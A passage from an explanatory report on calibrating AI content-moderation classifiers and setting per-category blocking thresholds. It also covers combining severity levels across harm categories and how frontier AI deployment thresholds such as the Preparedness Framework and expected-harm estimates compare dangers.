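| Both together | 2,000 | 1,400 | 70% | 0 |

*Invented counts.*

The pooled scores look perfectly calibrated, although they are 20 points too low for harassment and 20 points too high for dangerous content. If the system blocks everything that scores 0.6 or higher, one in ten of these harassment blocks is a mistake, and so are half of the dangerous content blocks. Pooling can never raise the ECE if the bins stay the same, because errors in opposite directions cancel and errors in the same direction are averaged. The pooled result also depends on how many items come from each category. If nine-tenths of the items were harassment, 86% of the pool would be violations, and an analyst might raise all the scores, making the dangerous content scores even less accurate.

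Many studies calculate ECE from the model's confidence in the label it chose, safe or unsafe. This puts items scored 0.1 and 0.9 in the same bin, because the model is 90% confident in its label for each. If the bin has equal numbers of both, and 80% of the items scored 0.9 are violations but none of those scored 0.1 are, then 90% of the labels are correct. The ECE is therefore 0, although each score is off by 10 points. For setting thresholds, it is safer to use the version of ECE that compares scores with the share of items that are violations.

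### How well calibrated guard models are

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for users' prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for chatbots' responses (MD-Judge). WildGuard's ECE on prompts ranged from 4.4% on one dataset to 33.8% on another. Several of the models, including WildGuard, gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%, so a classifier can sort items well and still produce misleading scores.

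Newer guards do somewhat better on average but vary just as much. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares 13 guard models on seven datasets. The model it introduces, LLaDA-Guard, has the lowest average error at 8.75%, ranging from 1.9% to 16.0%. Granite Guardian 2B has an error of 3.3% on one set of chatbot responses and 65.4% on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

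Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, shows that pooling can hide large calibration errors on individual benchmarks. Hu gave language models about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks and asked them to flag harmful content. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest pooled ECE of the five models in the main ranking, at 0.127. But its ECE was 0.039 on Aegis and 0.446 on BeaverTails, where it missed 94% of the harmful items. Its average ECE over the seven benchmarks was 0.172. Part of the gap between the average and the pooled figure may be noise, since ECE tends to come out too high in small samples, but noise can't explain an ECE of 0.446.

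Hu also calculated the error separately for harmful and harmless items. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones, because the model flagged nearly everything. These figures show which mistakes a model tends to make, but they don't measure calibration alone. If exactly 70% of the items scored 0.7 are violations, those scores are perfectly calibrated. Yet when the violations are assessed separately, the model is right about all of them with a confidence of only 0.7, which counts as an error of 0.3.

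All these comparisons are between datasets, which differ in source and format as well as in the harms they cover. Liu and colleagues point out that guard models and datasets categorize harms differently, which makes it hard to compare categories directly. In Hu's results, the pair of datasets that comes closest to comparing narrow categories is ToxiChat, which contains offensive dialogue, and ToxiGen, which contains statements about social groups. Five of the six general-purpose models were better calibrated on ToxiChat. If calibration differs between two kinds of offensive language, a builder shouldn't assume that it is the same for harassment and weapons instructions.

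### Adjust the scores in each category

A common remedy for overconfident scores is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by one number, T:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = ln(p / (1 − p)) / T

With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25. The builder picks the T that best fits one set of labelled items and checks the result on another.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) used this method on ResponseGuard, a model that screens chatbots' answers to text and images, and reduced its ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. For Hu's six general-purpose models, the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the error fell to between about a sixth and a third of its original size.

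Temperature scaling keeps items in the same order and leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 still flags the same items. At any other threshold, the decisions can change. With a threshold of 0.25 and T = 2, an item scored 0.1 passes before scaling but is flagged after it. A builder who rescales the scores has to reconsider the thresholds.

A single temperature can't correct the scores in the invented example, because it moves every 0.7 to the same new value. The builder has to adjust each category separately. For harassment, a temperature of about 0.39 turns 0.7 into 0.9. For dangerous content, no temperature turns 0.7 into 0.5, so the builder also has to shift the log-odds, here by −0.85.

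ResponseGuard's 1.5% is a pooled figure, since the model returns one probability for harm of any kind. Na's results can be split into text and image cases. The model was wrong on 15.3% of text cases, with an average confidence of 89.5%, and on 20.1% of image cases, with an average confidence of 83.5%. It was therefore overconfident by about 5 points on text and 4 on images, so at least these two errors don't cancel when pooled. Its calibration could still differ between harm categories.

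### Turn costs into thresholds

A builder with calibrated scores can derive a threshold from the losses assigned to the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that an item is a violation, C_FP the loss from blocking a harmless item, and C_FN the loss from letting a violation through. Correct decisions have zero loss.

- Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP.
- Allowing has an expected cost of p × C_FN.

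Blocking is at least as good when (1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN. Solving for p gives the rule:

block when p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a wrongful block counts as a loss of 1 in either category, a missed harassment item as a loss of 3, and a missed dangerous item as a loss of 99. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25 for harassment and 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01 for dangerous content.

If a harassment item and a dangerous-content item both have p = 0.10, blocking either one has an expected loss of 0.90. The expected loss from allowing them is 0.10 × 3 = 0.30 for the harassment and 0.10 × 99 = 9.90 for the dangerous content.

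| Thresholds | Harassment item | Dangerous item | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 for both | Allow, 0.30 | Allow, 9.90 | 10.20 |
| 0.01 for both | Block, 0.90 | Block, 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 0.25 and 0.01 | Allow, 0.30 | Block, 0.90 | 1.20 |

*Invented costs.*

If the builder has to use one threshold, the better choice depends on the volume of each kind of item. A threshold of 0.01 wastes 0.60 on every such harassment item, while 0.25 wastes 9.00 on every such dangerous item. So 0.01 is much better when the two are equally common, but 0.25 wastes less in total once there are more than 15 of these harassment items for each dangerous one.

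Imbalances of that size do occur. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) uses estimates from chatbot logs in which sexual content is about 120 times as common as self-harm. In a benchmark, the older model Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to refuse 29.9% of sexual prompts and 7.8% of self-harm prompts, roughly a fourfold difference. Weighting by how common such prompts are raises the difference to more than 400-fold. This figure compares the number of answers and doesn't measure how much harm each one does.

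If "medium" marks the same amount of harm in two categories, missing a "medium" item can be equally bad in both. The thresholds may still differ, because a wrongful block can be worse in one category than in the other. For example, blocking someone who is asking for help with self-harm is usually worse than blocking a harmless joke. If we assign a loss of 9 to a miss in both categories, and a loss of 3 to a wrongful block in one and 1 in the other, the thresholds are 0.25 and 0.10.

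An auditor can also use the rule to work backwards from a threshold. On calibrated scores, a threshold t makes sense only if a miss is (1 − t) / t times as bad as a wrongful block. A threshold of 0.1 implies that a miss is 9 times as bad, and the common choice of 0.5 implies that the two mistakes are equally bad. A company that uses 0.5 for everything is acting as if letting through working bomb instructions were no worse than blocking a harmless question about chemistry.

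Very low thresholds are hard to check. Suppose the builder labels 1,000 items scored close to 0.01 and finds 10 violations. The 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the right decision for these items is unclear. The overall ECE doesn't help much because a bin from 0 to 0.1 mixes items the system should allow with items it should block.

### Send uncertain items to people

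A third option is to send the content to a human reviewer. If a review costs 0.2 and the reviewer is always right, the system should block harassment at p = 0.80 or above, allow it below about 0.07, and send everything in between to review. For dangerous content, the upper threshold is also 0.80, but the lower one falls to about 0.002. A higher cost for misses therefore widens the range for review, and the system blocks less automatically than the simple rule suggests.

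Review helps more with some classifiers than with others. When Hu removed the half of the items each model was least confident about, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B. Temperature scaling can't change these results, because it doesn't affect which items a model is least confident about.

Costs can also decide which classifier to use. Hu compares models by

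R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × M,

where π is the share of content that is harmful, FA is the share of harmless items that the model flags, M is the share of harmful items that it misses, and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. Suppose 5% of content is harmful. With equal costs, OLMo-2-7B (R = 0.12) beats the larger Qwen2.5-32B (0.18), because OLMo flags few harmless items. If a miss costs ten times as much, Qwen wins by 0.22 to 0.36. A builder may therefore want a different classifier for harassment than for dangerous content, as well as a different threshold.

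### When the costs share no unit

To use the cost rule, builders must measure, in the same unit, how bad each of the two mistakes in a category is. Some will refuse to put a number on silencing a victim or helping a poisoner, but they can still set thresholds in a principled way.

With **separate error limits**, the builder limits one kind of mistake in each category, then picks the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes of the other kind. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that watches a chatbot's answer as the chatbot writes it. Its threshold is set to stop as many harmful answers as possible while interrupting no more than 10% of safe ones. For one chatbot, that threshold caught 90% of the harmful answers in the calibration data within 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a stricter limit of 5% cut this to 77%. The method works even though the scores aren't probabilities. The 10%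 limit led to a threshold of 1.39 for one chatbot and 2.66 for another, so equal error rates can require different thresholds.

The builder can limit different mistakes in different categories. To use invented figures, the builder might allow wrongful blocks of at most 1% of harmless posts for harassment, and misses of at most 2% of violations for dangerous content. To be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 2%, the builder needs to test the classifier on 149 known violations, even if it misses none of them.

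The method also needs scores that are spread out. Na examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. When false alarms were limited to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

**Fixed prohibitions.** A company can decide to block some content whatever the benefit of allowing it, but a classifier still has to identify that content and will make mistakes. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) addresses part of this problem in its grading instructions. In nine of its 11 harm categories, a response is a violation if it scores 2 for either legitimising or enabling a harm. Child sexual exploitation has the same threshold, but graders may not assume benign intent or make exceptions for stories, so the same text can score higher there than in other categories.

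**Open policy choices.** Where neither limits nor prohibitions determine the threshold, someone has to choose it. The company can publish the threshold, who chose it and how it affects each kind of error, without claiming to have calculated it. If the scores are calibrated, the threshold still implies that one kind of error is a certain number of times as bad as the other. People who think the harms have no common unit don't have to accept that number as a measurement, but if it looks absurd, they have reason to reconsider the threshold.

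### What vendors set by default

Microsoft's default threshold for text is "medium" in all four categories. According to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, the default for image models is "low" in all four. The default therefore differs between text and images but not between harm categories. This may reflect the common view that images are worse than text, but Microsoft defines image levels separately, so a "low" image isn't necessarily as mild as a "low" text.

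Microsoft's definitions don't show that the same level is an equally good reason to block content in every category, so customers should treat the uniform setting as a starting point and change it.

Customers may change the threshold in the wrong direction, because Microsoft's guide swaps the labels "least restrictive" and "most restrictive". Google labels its equivalent settings correctly. A customer who trusts Microsoft's labels might pick "High" for a children's service, but that setting blocks only the most severe content. Unless another category caught it, the filter would let through a message telling someone to kill themselves because they are worthless, which is Microsoft's own example of "medium" self-harm. A customer can check the labels in a minute by sending a text that the filter rates "low" and seeing which settings block it.

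Google's default thresholds once differed by category. In the API guide for PaLM, the model family before Gemini, the defaults block derogatory and toxic text from a "low" probability upwards, but sexual, violent, dangerous and medical text only from "medium". (The guide's introduction instead gives "medium" for all six categories.) By the cost rule, a lower threshold implies that a miss is worse relative to a wrongful block, which would make missing an insult worse than missing dangerous advice. But wrongly blocking a medical question may also do more harm than wrongly blocking a rude remark, or the classifier may have given insults lower scores.

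The adjustable filters on recent Gemini models are off by default, so most of the blocking now comes from the fixed protections. Google says these cover harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, and that separate fixed filters block child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal data such as account numbers. The description of the adjustable "dangerous content" category also mentions weapons, so one category can contain both a prohibition and a range that developers control. This is sensible when the worst items in a category are far worse than the rest.

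### Is the threshold at fault, or the classifier?

When a filter blocks too much or too little, a different threshold may help, or the classifier may be unable to separate harmful from harmless content. Auditors can distinguish these cases by reporting the AUC, the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, and a value of 50% is no better than chance.

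*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services in 2024 with more than five million queries about hate speech. Two of the services and two of the datasets show the contrast. Civil Comments contains mostly explicit hate speech, and ToxiGen mostly implicit, some of it machine-generated.

| Service and dataset | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed | Accuracy | AUC |
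|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, Civil Comments | 3.3% | 20.9% | 87.8% | 97.2% |
| Perspective, ToxiGen | 1.2% | 75.4% | 61.6% | 82.9% |
| Google, Civil Comments | 58.4% | 1.8% | 69.9% | 67.4% |
| Google, ToxiGen | 39.1% | 35.5% | 62.7% | 65.0% |

*From Hartmann and colleagues. "Google" is the text moderation in its Natural Language API.*

Hartmann and colleagues take the AUC's tendency to exceed accuracy as a sign that thresholds may be causing some of the errors. The comparison needs care, because AUC is normally higher than accuracy even at the best threshold. If the scores of hateful and harmless texts follow two normal curves with the same spread, and there are equally many of each, the best possible accuracy is

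Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2),

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. For Perspective on ToxiGen this gives about 75%, compared with the actual 61.6%. On that assumption, a better threshold would remove about 13 points of error and leave 25 that only a better classifier could remove. For Google on ToxiGen the formula gives about 61%, slightly below the actual 62.7%, so a new threshold would hardly help.

Perspective's results also show that a uniform threshold can produce very different miss rates within a single harm category. It missed about a fifth of the hateful texts in one dataset and three-quarters in the other. Separate thresholds would help only if the system could identify the kind of text before applying one. Separate thresholds are easier to apply to harassment and dangerous content, because many classifiers score them separately.

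Guard models' results also depend on the threshold. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B reach their best F1 scores at thresholds near 0.1, well below the usual 0.5. In *Safety Reconstructed*, the smaller ShieldGemma 2B ranks unsafe responses well on one set of chatbot responses (an area under the precision-recall curve of 91 out of 100), but its F1 score is only 26 at a threshold of 0.5.

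Changing a threshold can also have a large effect on one kind of content and little effect on another. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports that a chatbot behind the Jev filter answered few of the harmful prompts in one dataset over a wide range of thresholds, because the filter gave nearly all of those prompts very high scores. In a second dataset, the chatbot answered substantially more of the harmful prompts as the threshold rose. Someone who tested only on the first dataset would conclude that the threshold barely mattered.

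Other errors come from the classifier itself. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful, and its AUC for that group was 49%. Hartmann and colleagues also swapped group names in otherwise identical sentences. Replacing a majority-group term with "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on average. A harmless sentence that would have scored 0.4 might then score 0.64 and cross a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to let that sentence through would also let through a good deal of real hate speech. The self-harm study *Beyond the Flag* found that OpenAI's score for self-harm instructions barely differed between levels of suicide risk, so no cut points on that score could separate those levels.

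In an older audit, summarised by Hartmann and colleagues, Mahomed and colleagues (2024) had GPT generate 3,309 synopses of 100 popular US television shows and ran them through OpenAI's moderation service. The service flagged a substantial portion, and more in some genres than in others. Hartmann and colleagues call this over-moderation, which it is if the product is a tool for screenwriters. But a crime synopsis does depict violence, so the classifier may have been right about the category and the threshold wrong for that use. The flags alone don't show whether the classifier or the threshold was at fault.

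These audits are from 2024 or earlier, and the Microsoft service that Hartmann and colleagues tested is not the four-level filter described here. The scores are now less useful than the method, which a buyer can repeat on each category of a current filter.

### The case for one threshold

A single threshold is easy to explain, and a developer who changes it knows that the change applies to every category. Users may also value consistency. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which consistent moderation across types of content, users and regions increased trust. With separate thresholds, the outcome also depends on which category the classifier assigns, so the same threat could be allowed as harassment but blocked as violence.

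The strongest practical argument for using the same threshold in every category is lack of data. *Look Before You Restore* (2026), a study of automated image repair, estimated the same threshold from five sets of about 220 cases each. Four sets gave values from 0.46 to 0.66, and the fifth gave no acceptable threshold. A builder with 200 labelled items in a category could easily mistake such noise for a real difference between categories. The true proportion of violations is also often unknown or changing, which is one reason *Safety Reconstructed* gives for using 0.5 throughout.

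But using the same threshold for every category doesn't guarantee that people are treated equally. In the invented example at the start of this section, people whose posts score 0.7 face very different risks of a wrongful block depending on the category. A shortage of data is a reason not to fit a separate calibration for each category, but it doesn't rule out separate thresholds, because how bad each kind of mistake is comes from judgement rather than fitting. A builder with one shared calibration can still set the threshold at 0.25 for harassment and 0.01 for dangerous content, though it would be wise to label extra items near 0.01.

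It is also possible to keep one visible threshold by moving the differences into the score. For each item, the system calculates

p × C_FN / ((1 − p) × C_FP)

and blocks at 1 or above. With the earlier costs and p = 0.10, the harassment item gets 0.33 and passes, while the dangerous item gets 11 and doesn't. A threshold of 1 then means the same action in every category, and developers have one number to adjust.

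With little data, the builder can reasonably start by sorting categories into two or three groups according to how serious their errors are, with one threshold per group. In *Look Before You Restore*, a group with too few cases uses the general threshold, and this fallback also suits harm categories. The builder can give a category its own threshold once a fresh set of labelled items confirms that the change reduces errors. If misses in a category could do severe harm, waiting for that evidence under a lenient general threshold is risky, so the builder should start with a strict threshold and relax it as the evidence comes in.

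## Combine levels from several categories into one result

A buyer choosing between two chatbots, or a regulator deciding which services need closer attention, often wants one result for the whole system. Producing it means merging the levels from each category, and every way of merging them assumes something about how levels compare across categories. A filter with a separate threshold for each category doesn't require that comparison.

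### Five rules, two systems

Suppose system A is medium in both harassment and dangerous content, and system B is low in harassment and high in dangerous content. If we number low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3, A's levels are 2 and 2, and B's are 1 and 3.

| Rule | A | B | Worse | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 2 | Tie | Each step up is equally large, in every category |
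| Sum | 4 | 4 | Tie | The same, and each category deserves one entry in the sum |
| Count at medium or above | 2 | 1 | A | "Medium" is an equally good place to start counting in every category |
| Maximum | 2 | 3 | B | A higher level is worse, whichever category it comes from |
| Profile (list every level) | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | Neither | Nothing about how categories compare |

*Invented systems.*

As in the earlier example of two users' posts, the averages depend on the numbers chosen for the levels.

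| Low, medium, high | Average for A | Average for B | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 10 | 2 | 5.5 | B |
| 1, 2, 2.5 | 2 | 1.75 | A |

All three codings keep the levels in order. The sums change in the same way as the averages. Anyone publishing an average should try at least one coding that widens the gap between the top two levels and one that narrows it, and drop the ranking if either coding changes it.

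One system has the worse average, whatever numbers the levels are given, if its share of categories at or above each level is never smaller than the other system's and is larger for at least one level. This test can't rank A and B, because all of A's categories are at medium or above, compared with half of B's, but half of B's are high and none of A's are. The test also counts a medium in one category the same as a medium in another. If the levels don't match across categories, a system can safely be ranked worse only if it is at least as bad in every category and worse in at least one.

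Sums and counts also depend on how the builder divides the categories. If the builder splits hate into racial and religious hate, a system that does badly on both gets two entries instead of one. The maximum is less sensitive to this but more sensitive to errors. If each of six harmless categories has a 5% chance of a mistaken "high", and the errors are independent, the maximum is wrong 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). With 12 categories, this rises to 46%.

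### The maximum in a medical test

*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* tests medical chatbots and reports both the maximum level and the breadth of each answer, which is the number of categories of risky language it contains. An answer with one potentially fatal instruction has the same maximum as an answer with that instruction plus milder problems in five other categories, but their breadths are 1 and 6. Reporting both avoids having to decide how many mild problems equal one potentially fatal one.

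The test still averages three AI judges' scores within each category. Suppose every judge spots a level 5 danger, but each assigns it to a different category and scores the other two categories 0. Each category then averages 1.67, so the maximum of the averages is also 1.67. Taking each judge's maximum first and then the median of those three maximums would give 5.

A combined score can hide differences between categories. In the same test, Mistral-7B and its medical version, BioMistral, had almost the same average combined score (1.43 and 1.41), but BioMistral scored 0.15 lower for mentions of high-risk drugs and 0.20 higher for overconfident claims. A buyer who saw only the combined scores would conclude that medical training had made no difference. These figures are also averages of ordinal scores, so their sizes are only a rough guide.

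### AI Harmonics

Vei and colleagues designed their measure, AIH, to rank harm categories without assuming any distances between severity levels. It works as follows:

1. Put M groups of affected people in order of severity, from 1 to M.
2. For each harm category, find the share of incident records that involve each group.
3. Plot a curve with the running total of these shares on the horizontal axis and rank divided by M on the vertical axis.
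4. Take the area under the curve, which lies between 0 and 1. A larger area means a more urgent category.

The area works out as

AIH = (r̄ − ½) / M,

where r̄ is the average rank. To apply it to systems A and B, we can use the three levels as the ranks, so M = 3. Both systems have an average rank of 2, so both get 0.5. This is the same tie that the coding 1, 2, 3 produced. If someone recodes the levels as 1, 2, 10, AIH doesn't change, but only because it discards the new numbers and returns to the ranks. So it doesn't avoid the problem of distances. It makes every step equal.

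The ranks also apply to groups of people rather than to harms, so a death and a bruise suffered by the same group would count equally. Vei and colleagues' illustrative order ranks artists and content creators lowest and the general public highest. Using this order and 816 annotations of real incidents, they scored political and economic harm highest at 0.85, physical harm at 0.73, and financial and business harm lowest at 0.51.

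Vei and colleagues randomly swapped neighbouring groups up to five times, and the ranking of harm categories barely changed. This suggests that small disagreements about the order of the groups would have little effect on the ranking. Reversing the whole order, however, would turn every score x into 1 − x and move political and economic harm from first place to last, at 0.15. The measure is useful for showing who bears each kind of harm, but a reader should see the order of the groups next to the scores.

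### Grades relative to other systems

MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, grades chatbots in 12 hazard categories and overall. According to *AILuminate* (2025), the grade depends on the percentage of a chatbot's responses that break the benchmark's rules, divided by the percentage for a reference system. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 is "Good", a lower ratio is "Very Good", and a ratio of 3 or more is "Poor". Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit, 0.1% rule-breaking responses. In each hazard category, the reference system's score is the worse of the scores from the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

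The percentages behind a grade therefore vary by category, as MLCommons' *GPT-4o mini (API)* results page shows.

| Hazard category | Violations for "Good" | Grade at 20% violations |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 5.6% to 16.7% | Fair |
| Suicide and self-harm | 7.5% to 22.4% | Good |
| Child sexual exploitation | 11.3% to 33.8% | Good |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 12.2% to 36.6% | Good |

*Ranges from MLCommons.*

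A chatbot could break the rules on a third of the prompts about child sexual exploitation and still be "Good" in that category, while breaking them on 17% of the hate prompts would make it only "Fair" there. The true rates are probably lower, because the automated evaluator tends to flag too many responses, but the reference system's rates have the same bias. Equal grades in two categories mean that the chatbot compares about equally well with the reference system in both. They don't show that violations are equally common or equally harmful. A buyer can use the grades to see where a product lags behind its competitors.

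The overall grade pools all the responses, so every violation counts the same. Suppose two chatbots each answer 1,000 prompts in each of 12 categories. One breaks the rules 240 times, all on intellectual property, and the other 240 times, all on weapons of mass destruction. Both have an overall violation rate of 2%, so they get the same overall grade. Each also gets "Good" in the category with violations and "Excellent" in the other 11, so a reader can tell which chatbot is more dangerous only from the category names. (The counts are invented, but the grades follow from the published ranges.)

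*AILuminate* lists a graded measure of harm as a possible improvement on its present yes-or-no judgement. The choice of rule affects how people see current models, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several frontier models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" under ordinary use.

### Counting risks in UK law

The UK's Online Safety Act requires online services to assess their own risks. In *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act*, the communications regulator Ofcom tells them to rate each kind of illegal content as a negligible, low, medium or high risk, based on how likely the harm is and what impact it could have. Like Greenfield and Paoli's priority levels, these ratings combine likelihood with severity, so two "medium" risks can differ in severity.

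Ofcom calls a service "multi-risk" if it has a medium or high risk of two or more kinds of illegal harm, and recommends extra safety measures for such services. A service with system A's levels is multi-risk and one with system B's levels is not, even though only B has a high risk. The rule makes sense for measures that help against many harms at once, such as better internal oversight, but it would be a poor way to rank services by danger.

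Ofcom also uses rules other than the count. Ofcom's *Draft amendments No 2 to the Illegal content Codes of Practice* proposes a crisis-response measure for any service at high risk of at least one harm on a specified list, and for large services at medium risk of at least one. This rule uses the highest risk level among the listed harms, with a lower threshold for large services. It would cover B if B's high risk is on the list, and A only if A is large and at least one of its medium risks is listed. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* ties another measure, automatic detection of known intimate images, to the service's size, its type and only one harm risk, that of intimate image abuse. Choosing a rule for each measure is easier to defend than using one overall score, because Ofcom can match the rule to the problem the measure addresses.

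The line between low and medium still matters, because a service with two medium risks is no longer multi-risk if it rates one of them "low". Services must robustly explain and support their "low" and "negligible" ratings with evidence, according to *What can we learn*, the law firm Wiggin's summary of Ofcom's December 2025 review of 104 risk assessments.

### One deployment limit for several dangers

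OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would deploy a model only if it was rated medium or lower in every category after safeguards, and would develop it further only if it was rated high or lower in every category.

This rule applies a cutoff to the maximum level, which assumes less than using the maximum to rank models. "High" persuasion and "high" weapons risk must each be bad enough to justify withholding the model, which is a match in the "same action" sense, but they don't have to be equally harmful. But if one category defines "high" too broadly, the rule will withhold models for too little reason, even if their levels in every other category are low.

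The second version, from April 2025, dropped the low and medium levels and stopped tracking persuasion. It kept High and Critical for biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A High model can now be released if OpenAI judges that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a Critical one needs safeguards during development as well. So "High" now means that the model needs protection against a particular danger, not that it can't be deployed, and the protection differs by category.

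*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the new definitions. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, and High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Both definitions describe what a model can do, so they don't establish that the expected harm is equal in the two categories.

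A rule like this also doesn't cover any danger that isn't on its list. In April 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 for GPT-5.5. But Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold at the time, so this result didn't trigger it.

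### Convert the levels to expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose replacing verbal thresholds for misuse with estimates of expected harm. For each way of attacking, or pathway, they calculate

expected annual harm = N × P × h.

The expected harm per year from one pathway is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the expected harm from one success. The harm due to AI is the difference between this figure with and without the model, added up over all pathways. This total is then multiplied by an exposure factor, which is 1 if anyone can use the model through a public interface, lower if access is restricted, and possibly higher if anyone can download the model.

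The cyber example starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. It divides this cost among ten pathways and estimates how many attempts a model like Mythos Preview would add to each. Four of the pathways show how the calculation works.

| Pathway | Extra attempts per year | P | h | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 0.12 | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
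| Ransomware against large organizations | 5,000 | 0.60 | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 1.2 | 0.002 | $3 billion | $7.2 million |
| National-scale compromise | 0.24 | 0.001 | $10 billion | $2.4 million |

*Calculated from the inputs in Anterola and colleagues.*

Together, the ten pathways add $67.9 billion in harm a year. Anterola and colleagues compare this with $1 billion, the amount of damage that counts as catastrophic under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. To keep the total below that, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of what public access allows.

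But the two amounts measure different things, as they acknowledge. The $67.9 billion is a yearly total over many events, while the law's $1 billion applies to a single incident. They use the $1 billion only as an order-of-magnitude reference, and do not claim that any one attack would reach it. In the table, the extra phishing consists of 1.92 million successful attacks at $10,000 each. A successful national-scale attack would cause ten times the legal limit in damage, but it is so unlikely that it contributes 8,000 times less to the expected total than phishing does. Someone who worries mainly about catastrophes should therefore look at the probability of a single very large loss as well as the expected total.

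### Whether a common unit is worth it

With a common unit, the numbers aren't arbitrary, so nobody can recode $2 billion as $10 billion to change a ranking, and adding two losses makes sense. People can also dispute each input separately. For example, the $12 billion for ransomware counts only extra attempts. If existing attackers also used the model and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, that alone would add $32 billion.

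The inputs, however, are weak. The 90% confidence interval for the $500 billion runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and across that range the exposure limit falls from 7.4% to 0.74%. Anterola and colleagues chose the pathway figures to add up to the global total, and they guessed the exposure factors. For ransomware, P is 0.6, based on the 6 successes in 10 simulated attacks, but multiplying their estimates for the separate stages of an attack gives 0.084, about a seventh as much. They also leave out the help that AI gives defenders.

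The estimate is good enough to distinguish public access from strictly internal use, but not to certify a particular vetting scheme. The estimated harm from public access is far above $1 billion at either end of the interval for global losses. On the central estimate, it would still be about $18 billion if defenders cancelled out all the added harm from the less sophisticated pathways. The estimate for access limited to vetted users is $0.32 billion, but it would pass $1 billion if the true exposure were a little over three times the guess. Anterola and colleagues therefore base their proposed trigger on whether a model can complete the simulated attack at all, so it doesn't depend on the dollar figures.

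The method doesn't yet put different dangers on one scale either. For biological weapons, it would measure harm in casualties, but there is too little evidence to estimate any of the three factors with confidence, so the proposal gives no total. For AI that speeds up AI research, the limit is progress five times faster than the previous trend for at least three months, rather than an amount of expected harm.

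Casualties can be converted to dollars, but the exchange rate would be a value judgement. SB 53 avoids needing one by setting two limits, either of which is enough on its own: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Treating these as equal amounts of harm and counting only deaths would imply a value of about $20 million per life. A company that can't justify a common unit can also set a separate limit for each danger, in whatever unit suits it, and commit to act when a model passes any of them.
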